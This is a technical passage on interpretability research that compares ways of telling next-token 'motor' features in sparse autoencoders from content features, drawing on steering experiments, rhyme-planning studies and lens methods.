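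A feature that detects "recipe" can also pass, at least in Gemma. Cho and colleagues found that deleting such a detector usually lowers the score of the token it detects. The median change was 1.4 in layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B, where such detectors should still be common.

In Liu and Deng's work, "semantic" therefore means that a feature is tied to a coherent set of tokens, not that it represents a concept in the text. Among their examples from layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, one feature has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among its top tokens, which looks like the concept of cold. Another has "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exh". It could be a feature for writing the first piece of a word such as "exhale", and it scores higher than the cold feature on both similarity measures. A third has "your" and "yours" along with translations. The lists don't show whether any of these features fires before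 its words, on them or at some distance from them.

### What the encoder adds

The input list narrows the possibilities for a feature's role. The table shows what one might expect for four invented features in a model that, like Llama, has separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

| Invented feature | Input list | Output list | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector for "recipe" | recipe | unclear | almost never "recipe" |
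| Completion of "Los Angeles" | Los | Angeles | usually "Angeles" |
| Upcoming word "limit" | unclear | limit | usually "limit" |
| Concept of a limit | unclear | limit | seldom "limit" |

Reading both lists distinguishes the detector from the other features and shows the likely role of the "Los Angeles" feature, since "Angeles" often follows "Los". This is an advantage over κ, which ignores the encoder. The last two features remain indistinguishable. Both respond to something earlier layers computed from several words, such as "this phrase needs its last word" or "this passage states a bound". No single token's embedding corresponds to either, so both input lists may be meaningless. By the middle of Llama, hardly any features have a clear input list.

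In Gemma, the input list can actively mislead. The average cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder is about 0.8 in Gemma 2 9B, so with vectors of length 1 one can write

eᵢ = 0.8dᵢ + 0.6p

where p is perpendicular to dᵢ. Because E and U are the same matrix, a token's input score is 0.8 times its score along dᵢ plus 0.6 times its score along p. A sharp peak at "limit" in the output list will usually reappear in the input list. A late motor feature for "limit" could then look as if it fired on the word "limit", although it fires before it. The similarity drops to about 0.55 in early layers and is well below Gemma's level throughout Llama, so the two lists are more independent there.

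Even a perfectly accurate input list would not give the next-token hit rate. Over all of a feature's activations, that rate is

h = P(next token is in T, given that eᵢ · x + bᵢ > 0)

with T as the set of tokens at the top of the output list. The weights determine the condition, but the probability depends on which vectors x occur in real text and which words follow them. For the same reason, two features with the same decoder direction can have different roles. An encoder direction reveals more about a feature's role if the researcher knows what each direction in the residual stream stands for, and learning that again requires text or a complete account of the earlier layers.

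*Query Lens*, a 2026 method, also interprets each feature through both its encoder and its decoder, but it includes the indirect effects that arise when later parts of the model process the feature. Some features that had looked like random symbols under the logit lens then had a coherent theme, including one about food. The method could therefore recover content features in the middle of a model that Liu and Deng's criteria miss. However, a clearer theme does not show whether a food feature fires throughout a passage about cooking or just before the name of a dish.

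### Whether later positions look for the feature

Another part of the weights may bear more directly on the difference between holding a word and writing it. For a later position to use something in the residual stream, an attention head has to find it. Each head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from every position it could copy from, and it pays most attention where the two match best. Liu and Deng passed each feature's decoder direction through the query and key weights of the next layer. For feature i as the query and feature j as the key, the score in a head is

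sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of these vectors. A softmax over all features j then simulates how the head would divide its attention among them.

A feature counts as a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten features that attend to it most give it over a quarter of their attention on average. About 2.9 percent of features qualified in Gemma 2 2B, 6.2 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 0.9 percent in Llama. Removing a key hub from a prompt changed the attention that later positions gave to its position. The median changes were small, mostly around 0.001, but typically 9 to 37 times as large as those for control features.

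If motor features only help predict the next token, later positions should rarely need to attend to them, so a "limit" feature that is also a key hub would be a better candidate for a content feature than one that isn't. Liu and Deng did not divide their features this way. They did find that features with coherent output lists generally take less part in attention than other features, in both Gemma models and in the later layers of Llama. Many motor features in late layers would explain this, but so would content features that are used only by heads further up the model, since the analysis stops at the next layer. In early Llama layers, features with coherent input lists can take more part in attention, which makes sense if attention carries the token's identity to other positions.

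The simulation also has every feature in the dictionary compete for attention at once, while only a small fraction are active on a real prompt. Query and key weights determine only where a head attends. The analysis omits the separate weights that determine what the head copies from that position, so a head could attend to a position because of the "limit" feature but copy something else.

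## Forcing features on: input and output scores in Gemma 2

A feature's weights show which tokens it could promote, but later layers may cancel or change that effect. Researchers can check the actual effect by forcing the feature on while the model runs and comparing the output with what the model writes otherwise. Several groups have done this with Gemma 2, mostly to find features that steer the model towards a chosen subject. Arad and colleagues turned the comparison into an output score and paired it with an input score, calculated from the text on which a feature fires. Neither score uses the token that follows when a feature fires without being forced, so they can't replace the next-token test.

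### Describing a feature by its effect

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "output feature" for a feature that causes an easily described property of the model's output. Its example, a feature from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, made the model write words associated with reputation. The text it fired on had no simple description, except that words about reputation were likely to come next. This feature is probably a motor feature for a group of words, though the definition of an output feature doesn't require that.

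Paulo and colleagues tested such descriptions with a method they call intervention scoring. They took passages in which a feature fires and cut each one off at the first token where it does. From that token on, they added extra activation while Gemma wrote up to eight more tokens, and they also let Gemma continue normally. Llama 3.1 8B saw which tokens had become more probable in ten of the passages and proposed a description z, such as "reputation". The score, which came from 30 other passages, is

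S = average of ln p(z | changed text) − average of ln p(z | normal text)

where p is the probability that a scoring model gives the description after reading the text. If "reputation" has a probability of 2 percent after the changed text and 0.5 percent after the normal text, the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39.

Features from trained SAEs scored higher than features from a randomly initialised one, and scores rose in later layers. Paulo and colleagues also measured how well a language model could recognise the tokens on which a feature fires, given a description of when the feature naturally fires. This measure had a slight negative correlation with the intervention score. On average, features whose firing was harder to describe were therefore slightly easier to describe by their effects, but the relationship is too weak to classify individual features.

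Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared descriptions based on a feature's inputs with descriptions based on its outputs. A language model wrote one description from the text that activates a feature most, another from the feature's logit-lens tokens, and a third from the tokens whose scores changed most when the researchers forced the feature on in 32 random passages. For the input test, another model used each description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. A description passed if the feature was more active, on average, on the sentences that should activate it. For the output test, the researchers generated one set of texts with the feature forced on and two more with random features forced on. A judge then tried to pick the set that matched the description,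 with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

In GPT-2's residual stream, descriptions from activating text passed the input test for 44.4 percent of features, compared with 23.7 percent for descriptions from logit-lens tokens. The two did about equally well on the output test, at 44.1 and 42.8 percent. Combining all three sources raised the input result to 60.4 percent and the output result to 47.2 percent. In Gemma 2 2B, descriptions from logit-lens tokens did better on the output test than those from activating text, at 56.5 percent compared with 49.2 percent.

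Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the descriptions of 100 Gemma features themselves. The input and output descriptions were similar for 41 features, the output description was broader for 23, the two were complementary for another 23, and they had no clear relation for 13. One feature fires on text about business and financial competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Both descriptions would be accurate whether it is a motor feature that fires on "trade" just before "war" or a content feature for fierce competition, so we can't tell from them which it is.

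### How to calculate the two scores

Arad and colleagues avoid written descriptions and use the feature's 20 highest-scoring tokens under the logit lens. For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature fires strongly and find the token with the strongest activation in each. Then

input score = (number of those tokens on the feature's list) / (number of those tokens)

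Suppose a detector for "recipe" fires most strongly on "recipe" or "recipes" in 43 of 50 sentences, and on words outside its list in the other seven. Its input score is 0.86. A feature that fires on "speed" just before "limit" has an input score of zero if its list contains only forms of "limit".

For the output score, they give Gemma the neutral prompt "In my experience," and change the feature's activation aᵢ to

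aᵢ + 10 · a_max

where a_max is the strongest activation of any feature at that point. After the remaining layers have run, they find the token on the feature's list that ranks highest in Gemma's prediction. If r is its rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary, then

P = (1 − r / |V|) · p

output score = P(feature forced on) − P(normal run)

For example, in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the highest-ranked token on the list in the normal run might be "hair", ranked 5,000th with a probability of 0.00002. P is then 0.95 × 0.00002, or 0.000019. If forcing the feature on moves "hair" to first place with a probability of 0.6, P rises to just under 0.6, and the output score is about 0.60.

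The rank has almost no effect on the output score. At most 100 tokens can each have a probability of 1 percent or more, so any such token ranks in the top 100 and has a weight of at least 0.999 in this vocabulary. In practice, the score is close to the probability of the most likely token on the list. A feature that gave 20 synonyms a probability of 5 percent each would score about 0.05, even though its tokens would account for all of the probability. The score is therefore higher for features that promote one dominant word than for features that promote a concept with many names.

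Like κ, the output score does not measure where else a feature fires. Forcing the feature on bypasses the encoder and adds 10 · a_max · dᵢ to the reconstruction.

### Scores by layer in Gemma 2

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, 2,600 and 4,200 in total, from public dictionaries of about 16,000 features per layer. In the first half of both models, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

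A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B shows one extreme. Forms of "primary" are at the top of its token list, and it has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues forced it on strongly after "She saw a", Gemma wrote "school" over and over, as if the prompt had ended with "primary". The feature clearly affected the output, but its output score was low because the score counts only tokens on the feature's own list.

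The other, in layer 22, has forms of "hair" at the top of its list. Its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.81. At a well-chosen strength, the same prompt led to a sentence about a girl in a crowd with "her hair a mess". At a higher strength, Gemma just repeated "hair".

The few features with high scores on both measures often behave more like the "primary" feature. One in layer 18, with an output score of 0.22, fires on "contact", but forcing it on made Gemma write "lenses", the 18th token on its list. A feature in layer 3 that fires on "have" promoted "been", its tenth token. Both appear to be detectors whose lists happen to include a word that often comes next. Arad and colleagues found that features with high input scores tended to make Gemma write words that commonly occur alongside their top token. The next-token rule could also misjudge the "have" feature if it used the logit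 lens, because it would count every "have been" in the text as a hit.

The high input scores in early layers depend partly on Gemma's shared matrix for reading and writing tokens. In Llama 3.1, which has separate matrices, a detector for "primary" would probably have an input score near zero.

The features in the middle layers may have a clear role despite their low scores. Arad and colleagues suggest that they perform intermediate steps. A content feature for limits that fires on "may not exceed" would have an input score of zero, and its output score could also be low if later layers used the concept without producing words for it. The logit lens may also list the wrong tokens for it. We should therefore expect many content features halfway through the model to score low on both measures.

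### What the scores leave open

The "hair" feature could be a motor feature that fires just before the word, as on "blonde" in "her long blonde hair", or a content feature that fires on words like "braided" and "shampoo" in passages that never use the word "hair". Its input score would be zero in both cases, because it doesn't fire on "hair" itself. Its output score would also be the same, because the researchers force it on after the same unrelated prompt. Its hit rate would differ, because "hair" would usually come next if it were a motor feature and seldom if it were a content feature.

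The input score uses the token at position t, where the feature fires, while the next-token test uses the token at t + 1. The output score uses a prompt on which the feature normally doesn't fire. A high input score is still useful evidence against a motor role, since detectors of the current token nearly always fail the next-token rule. But a low input score with a high output score could come from either a motor feature or a late content feature. Another feature in Gemma 2 2B, in layer 19, could also be either. It has an input score of 0, an output score of 0.45, and a list that begins with "crime", "corruption", "violence" and "fraud".

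The input score also depends on having suitable text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 2B features that had never fired in the reference corpus and gave the model prompts built from each feature's output tokens and descriptions. The prompts activated 62 percent of the features from the residual stream, but only 9 percent of those from the MLP blocks. For 73 percent of the activated features, a single token from the lists was enough. Many seemingly dead features therefore respond to the words they are linked to, or to closely related ones, but a corpus without those words can't show this.

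### Forcing a feature beyond its usual strength

An output score describes a feature at ten times the strongest activation of any feature on the prompt. Suppose the strongest activation is 60 and the feature under test usually fires at about 20. The forced activation of 600 is then 30 times its usual strength. Paulo and colleagues warn that any sufficiently strong intervention can look easy to interpret, because it makes the model produce the same few tokens whatever the prompt. They recommend comparing features at a fixed size of effect, which they measure with the KL divergence:

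σ = average over prompts of Σₜ p(t) ln (p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability of token t in the normal run and q(t) is its probability with the feature forced on. If the intervention raises a very unlikely token's probability to 22 percent and scales down all other probabilities by the same factor, σ is −ln 0.78, or about 0.25.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues adjusted each feature's strength to reach a divergence of 0.25 or 0.5. At a divergence of 1, the output test gave similar results but the text broke down, and a feature for buying produced long strings of "purchase". The "hair" feature's output score of 0.81 implies a divergence of at least 1.65 on the neutral prompt, more than three times the higher setting Gur-Arieh and colleagues used. Arad and colleagues' own steering experiments also worked best at lower strengths. For three other features with high output scores, the best factors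 were 1.6, 4 and 6 rather than 10.

Very strong forcing brings the output score closer to the logit lens itself. As the factor s grows, the final normalisation removes the extra length and leaves mostly the feature's direction:

norm(x̂ + s · a_max · dᵢ) → norm(dᵢ)

If the remaining layers changed nothing, Gemma's final scores would approach U · norm(dᵢ), the same projection that produced the feature's list. The feature's top token would then be Gemma's top prediction by construction. Few layers remain near the end of the model, so a high output score there may mostly reflect a peaked projection. The score is more informative for features in earlier layers, because more layers could have altered the effect.

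Using one factor for all features also makes them harder to compare. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the strength a feature needs depends on how many other decoder directions lie close to its own. In its example, a feature in a dense cluster pushes the model past a refusal threshold at a much lower strength than an isolated feature does. Some differences in output score may therefore come from how crowded the decoder directions are around each feature.

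Forcing a content feature to such a level could easily make the model write the feature's word, even if the feature never has that effect in ordinary text. When Gurnee and colleagues added a "lightning" direction to Claude's activations, Claude did not immediately write the word, but it might well have if the direction had been added at a much higher strength.

Removing a feature where it fires naturally would be closer to its normal role. If T is the feature's token list, one could calculate

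effect = average over natural firings of [p(T) with the feature − p(T) without it]

Removing a motor feature for "limit" after "breaking the speed" might lower the word's probability from 60 to 35 percent, an effect of 0.25. Removing a content feature on "strictly positive" might lower it from 0.001 to 0.0005 percent, which is almost nothing. Liu and Deng's ablations measured changes in a token's score instead of its probability, so they can miss this difference. The effect on probability would not be conclusive either, because a content feature may help produce its word when the passage is about to use it.

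### Choosing features for steering

Arad and colleagues developed the output score to find features that can steer the model, and it does this fairly well. They forced features on while Gemma continued 50 neutral openings, such as "She saw a", by up to 20 tokens, and counted how often tokens from the feature's list appeared. The average rose from about 0.5 to 0.6 per text without any selection to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Random selections of the same size made no significant difference. Scores are higher in later layers, but this doesn't fully explain the gain, because selecting among late features alone also raised the average, from about 0.8 to the same range.

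This measure overlaps with the score, since both count the same 20 tokens. A more independent check came from AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and co-authors introduced in 2025 to compare steering methods. It pairs features with written concepts. A language model then gives the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The result is the harmonic mean of these ratings. Arad and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B.

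| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

LoRA trains a small set of additional weights on examples of the concept. At layer 20, the strictest selection almost triples the result that AxBench reported for SAEs. Selection accounts for only part of this gain, because Arad and colleagues' result without selection was already higher. Selection raised that baseline by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31. The selected features also cover fewer concepts, and a method that drops the concepts it steers badly has an advantage over LoRA,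 whose average includes all of them.

*From Input to Output* (2026) takes this into account by measuring performance across different shares of retained concepts. On 500 pairs of concepts and features from Gemma 2 2B, a language model selected features using descriptions of both their inputs and their effects. The area under its performance curve was 30.5 percent larger than for the output score and 23.2 percent larger than with no selection. The output score's area was therefore about 6 percent smaller than with no selection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) was more favourable to the output score, but in all three models it tested, another criterion, Δ Token Confidence, gave better steering results with the same number of selected features.

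Where a feature fires can also be a poor predictor of what happens when it is forced on. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the coefficients used to select features with the effects of steering along the same directions. Depending on the setting, the typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect, and the coefficient and effect had opposite signs in 21 to 50 percent of pairs.

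Testing features one at a time may also miss effects that several of them share. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that rank features by how differently they fire on two sets of examples and then steer with the top 100. Replacing the lower-ranked 50 with random features ranked between 50th and 150th sometimes gave better results. They attribute this partly to feature splitting, because the features produced by a split can have very different ranks. Adding close neighbours of the top features raised one method's success rate at making Llama 2 7B less toxic from 80.8 to 85.3 percent, but made almost no difference in Gemma 2 2B (73.77 and 73.79 percent).

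Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, provide the most direct evidence that content features can steer too. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B with the subject tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange. They counted a feature as detecting a subject in a post only if it fired on more than a set share of the post's tokens, and the lowest share they tried was 5 percent. If "baseball" makes up 1 percent of a post and a feature fires on 5 percent of it, at most a fifth of those firings can come just before the word, so features that pass this test are unlikely to be motor features for a single word.

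When Jørgensen and Hansen forced the selected features on, Gemma generated text about the matching subjects, and the AxBench results for several of the websites were about as good as LoRA's. Their full method also required an output score of at least 0.001, but dropping this condition changed the results only modestly. The number of features the dictionary allowed to be active at once also made little difference. Features that stay on through much of a passage can thus steer the model towards their subject when forced on, so a strong effect on the output does not show that a feature is a motor feature.

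## Words held for later and words about to be written

A language model writing rhyming verse sometimes selects a rhyming word well before the end of the line. A feature for that word influences what the model writes, as a motor feature does, but the word comes many tokens later. The next-token test covers only the next token, so it can't distinguish this feature from one for a concept the model never puts into words.

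### A rhyme chosen at the line break

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to graph how the features active on this prompt affect one another and the output. On the newline token between the two lines, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these promoted "say rabbit" features at the last position before the word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for sound and meaning combining at the end of the second line to favour "rabbit".

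The graph describes a simplified copy of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing features in Claude itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green", at one token position at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they did this at the newline. They then added "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the added word in 70 percent of cases. If they tried both words in every poem, that is 35 of 50 cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 56 to 81 percent. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either Claude doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some planned words.

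The plan also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. The "rabbit" features at the newline helped produce the word "like" by promoting features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line that led to "habit". When they added the "rabbit" feature, one of their sample lines ended in "a timid hare", which fits a feature for the animal better than one for the word.

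### How the next-token test classifies a plan

At the newline, the next token was "His", so a list headed by "rabbit" would score a miss. A feature that fired only at such line breaks would have a hit rate of zero and count as non-motor. That label is correct in that the feature doesn't make Claude write "rabbit" at once, but suppressing the feature changes the whole line. The "say rabbit" features, which are active on "starving", would score a hit.

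The "green" feature is harder to classify. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a different poem, where it played the same planning role, but it also fires on the word "green" in many ordinary contexts, including misspellings. If its strongest activations are on the word itself, the next-token test and the input score would both suggest that it detects a word just read. The feature is rarely used to plan a rhyme, and rare uses may not appear among the top activations.

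Models can also carry a rhyme forward in a way that gives the opposite result. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes models that begin the second line with little planning. Features that detect the approaching end of that line make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where a feature such as "rhymes with -ayed" is active. Similar features then activate in the second line and stay active until the model writes a rhyming word.

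Suppose one of these features is equally strong on each of the last four tokens before the rhyme, and its list contains the rhyming word. Its hit rate is then 25 percent, so it counts as motor under the 10 percent rule. If it were equally strong on each of the last 12 tokens, the hit rate would be about 8 percent and it would count as non-motor, even though its function would be the same.

### Rhyme plans in open models

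In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of first lines that had one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token of a new poem. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme of the second line in every model. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

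They also found an SAE feature that seems to take part in planning. Feature 5862, from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, fires on words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, it also fired on the newline after the first line, but not on the one after the second. A feature that responded only to the sound at the end of a line should have fired on both newlines, so the difference suggests that this one helps prepare for the next rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B also fires on the rhyming words, but its activation on the newline is no stronger than on words with a different rhyme.

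In one test, the first line ended in "weep". Maar and colleagues took the decoder direction of feature 5862, subtracted that of a feature for words like "deep", multiplied the result by 100, and added it at the newline. The second line rhymed with "night" in 832 of 1,000 attempts. The sample lines read normally and use "night", "bright" or "might" only at the end, whereas a strong intervention can make a model repeat a feature's words immediately.

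The feature at the newline supplies the rhyme, but when it takes effect depends on later parts of the model and the text that follows. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads attend to the last word of the first line and the newline throughout the second line, but they contribute much to the next-token prediction only at certain positions, usually near the end. MLP blocks in later layers turn the heads' output into predictions of particular words. Maar and colleagues copied only these two heads' activations from a steered run into an unsteered one. In four couplets, this reproduced between 59 and 93 percent of steering's effect on the choice between the two continuations.

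*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) examined smaller open models and found that interventions at the newline had no effect on the rhyme in 444 pairs and 8,640 generated lines. The interventions determined the next token almost every time, but their effect disappeared within the line. The study considers three explanations: planning may emerge only in larger models, its feature-based methods may miss a plan, or these models may choose the rhyme only when it is due. A further test that used no features also found nothing at the newline, which makes it less likely that the methods missed a plan. The result is compatible with the one for 23 models, most of which hardly responded at the newline but did respond at the last word. Forcing a feature on at a line break can therefore change the rhyme at the end of the next line in one model and only the next word in another.

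Models also plan outside poetry. Maar and colleagues asked models questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" or "heart", and steered the models at the question mark. This changed both the answer and the article before it. For example, steering towards "heart" made the models use "an" less often. The pattern held in all 23 models. A representation of "eye" can therefore make the model write "an" first and "eye" afterwards. A next-token test that lists only "eye" and its variants would miss the effect on the article, the same effect that Miller and Neo traced to their " an" neuron.

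Some positions may be more likely than others to hold material for later use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues trained an "oracle lens", a pair of models that describes an activation of Claude Haiku 4.5 in short phrases. At most positions, the phrases resembled the text about to come. At full stops, newlines and the closing tags of messages, they were often comments on the situation instead. In an email announcing that an AI system would be wiped, the oracle lens produced a phrase about the model's deletion at the timestamp, while text sampled from Claude at that point continued the timestamp. Researchers running a next-token test could report results for line breaks and punctuation separately, because an average over all positions might hide this difference.

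### The same word at different depths

A word's role can also change between layers at a single position. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". At the final position, the J-lens ranked 21 first at around layer 71 on their scale from 0 to 100. The next intermediate result, 42, ranked first about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, did so only in the final layers. All three numbers were present before Claude wrote anything, but only 49 was the next token. Neel Nanda and colleagues could not reproduce the arithmetic and poetry results in an open Qwen model, so this sequence may not occur in all models.

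To find where such changes usually happen in Claude, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the whole residual stream at 25 evenly spaced layers. They measured next-token accuracy as the share of positions where one of the highest-ranked lens tokens matched Claude's most likely next token. They also measured persistence, which is how often the top lens token stayed the same at nearby positions, compared with positions in shuffled order.

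| Layers | Their name for the band | Next-token accuracy | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 38 | sensory | near zero | near chance |
| about 38 to 92 | workspace | rises slowly | highest in the middle |
| above about 92 | motor | jumps | falls back towards chance |

Part of the jump is inevitable, because any lens of this kind gives the model's actual prediction at the last layer. Persistence should also fall there, since the predicted word usually changes with every token. The more informative finding is that for over half of the model's depth, the lens tokens persist but mostly don't match the next token.

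The exact boundaries are less certain. The 25 sampled layers are about 4 points apart on the scale, so only about two of them lie above 92. Gurnee and colleagues note that this spacing makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and that some models change more gradually. They also acknowledge that the lens may fail in the first third of the model, so the lack of readable words there does not show that none are present.

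"Motor" here describes a band of layers, but motor features may also occur outside it. The million-feature SAE was trained at layer 50, in the first third of the workspace band, and a feature there could still fire just before one particular word. A feature for a subject could also stay active in the last layers without much effect on the next token. Depth changes how likely each role is, but researchers still have to test the individual feature.

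### Naming a concept and avoiding it

An experiment with two opposite instructions gives stronger evidence that depth matters, because it measures effects on Claude's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a concept without stating it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Claude to name either the country described or a different one. They kept 63 items for which Claude's probability of naming the concept was normally at least 85 percent when it was asked for the concept and at most 15 percent when it was asked to avoid it.

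They then removed the J-lens direction for the implied concept, either at layers 38 to 54 or at layers 75 to 92.

| Layers changed | Asked to name France | Asked to avoid France |
|---|---|---|
| 38 to 54 | little change | "France" about five times as likely |
| 75 to 92 | "France" less likely | "France" even less likely than before |

The late result fits a direction that promotes the word, whatever the instruction. The early result fits a direction that later layers use to identify which answer to avoid. Removing another concept of the same category in the early layers had a significantly smaller effect, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the failures. However, the fivefold increase starts from a low failure rate. If that rate were 2 percent, it would rise to 10 percent, and Claude would still usually avoid the word.

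Both sets of layers lie inside the workspace band, so the direction for "France" seems to take on a motor role well before the jump in next-token accuracy above layer 92. This favours a gradual transition between holding a word and writing it over a clean boundary.

Claude can still name France after losing the early direction, possibly because this direction carries only a small part of what the model represents about a concept. When Gurnee and colleagues extracted vectors for concepts in a separate experiment, the part in the J-space accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of their variance. Later layers may be able to rebuild the word from the rest of the representation. If so, the early direction may still contribute to naming when it is present, even though Claude can name the country without it.

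The experiment used J-lens directions, which differ from SAE features in two ways. The J-lens computes a separate direction for "France" at every layer, whereas an SAE feature belongs to the layer where its SAE was trained. An SAE feature also has an encoder, so removing it changes only the positions where it fires, and by an amount that depends on its activation. The experiment still suggests that removing a layer 45 feature with "France" at the top of its list should make avoidance harder but leave naming intact, while removing such a feature from layer 85 should make the word less likely in both tasks. If a feature didn't follow this pattern, that would show that its firing conditions matter more than its depth.

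### Measuring how long a feature matters

Persistence could be an alternative to the next-token test, since a subject usually lasts longer than a prediction. It can be measured by how long a feature stays active, how long its effects last, or how long its word takes to appear. These durations differ for the "rabbit" features in Claude, which are active on a single token but influence the words of a whole line, with the word "rabbit" appearing at the end.

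Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, developed a measure that concerns the effects. For a direction v at position t in context c, they write K(c, τ) for the Jacobian that describes how a small change at t affects the final state τ tokens later. The lag coherence of v is

ρ(v) = average over c of ‖average over τ of K(c, τ)v‖ / average over c and τ of ‖K(c, τ)v‖

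The numerator averages the effects as vectors, so effects in opposite directions cancel, while the denominator averages only their lengths. ρ is 1 if a direction has the same kind of effect at every later position and 0 if its effects cancel completely. Ostrow and colleagues give a document's topic as an example of high lag coherence and word type, which changes from token to token, as an example of low coherence.

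The table gives the value for three invented directions in a single context, with effects at four successive positions. All effects lie along one line, and a minus sign means the effect has reversed.

| Effects | Length of the average | Average length | Lag coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

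The last direction affects only one position, but its lag coherence is perfect because it has no other effects that could cancel that one. Lag coherence therefore measures whether a direction's effects agree with one another, not how long they last. Duration instead affects the average size of the effects, which Ostrow and colleagues call the magnitude. They show that the J-lens picks up a direction with a strength equal to the product of its magnitude, lag coherence and context coherence. Context coherence measures whether the effect is similar in different texts.

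Their averages start one position later, at τ = 1, so they leave out the effect at position t, where the model predicts the next token. A direction that affected only this prediction would have a magnitude of zero and, by their convention, a lag coherence of zero. That would separate it from a direction with lasting effects, but only because the calculation leaves out the position where it acts. If that position were included, as it is in the J-lens of Gurnee and colleagues, the same direction would have a lag coherence of 1.

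Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task. A two-layer transformer had to predict tokens that depended on three hidden states, each moving around a ring of eight positions. One state stayed still apart from random changes, one moved two places per token, and one moved four, to the opposite side of the ring. The theory predicts that the J-lens picks up the stationary state most strongly and the one that moved four places least. This happened in every training run for the first layer and in all but one for the second. The researchers could also make the lens favour the faster states by adjusting the average. They suggest using such lenses to look for quickly changing information such as syntax, but they tested only toy models, not text or SAE features.

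This adjustment would not isolate motor features well. It multiplies the effect at each lag τ by e^(−iωτ), where ω sets the speed of change that the lens is most sensitive to. This factor always has magnitude 1, so if a direction acts at only one lag, its effect is equally visible at every ω.

A rhyme plan may also have low lag coherence. The "rabbit" features first make wording such as "like a" more likely, and later "rabbit" itself, and these effects probably point in different directions in the model's final state. A test that required high lag coherence could therefore exclude one of the clearest examples of a concept held for later use.

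Temporal SAEs are trained to find features that stay active across neighbouring tokens. For example, training could penalise the squared change in activation from one token to the next. A feature that is active at strength a for only one token would incur a penalty of 2a², with a² for turning on and a² for turning off. A feature that stays on at the same strength for 20 tokens would incur the same total penalty, so its penalty per active token would be one-twentieth as large. This favours features for lasting subjects over motor features, but it equally penalises a rhyme plan that is active only at a line break. It could also favour features for formatting or language, which last just as long as a subject.

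### Delay and reliability in place of two classes

A graded account would record how soon a feature's word follows and how reliably. With T as the feature's token list, let

F(k) = P(a token in T appears among the next k tokens, given that the feature fires)

F(1) is the next-token hit rate, which the 10 percent rule measures on the strongest activations. The table extends the earlier invented examples and adds a feature for a rhyme chosen at a line break. The figures for the "dog" feature assume that its tokens make up 6 percent of the passages where it fires.

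| Invented feature | F(1) | F(10) | F(100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing "Los Angeles" | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| Rhyme chosen at a line break | 0% | 85% | 88% |
| Concept of a dog | 14% | 51% | over 99% |
| Concept of a limit | 2% | 6% | 20% |

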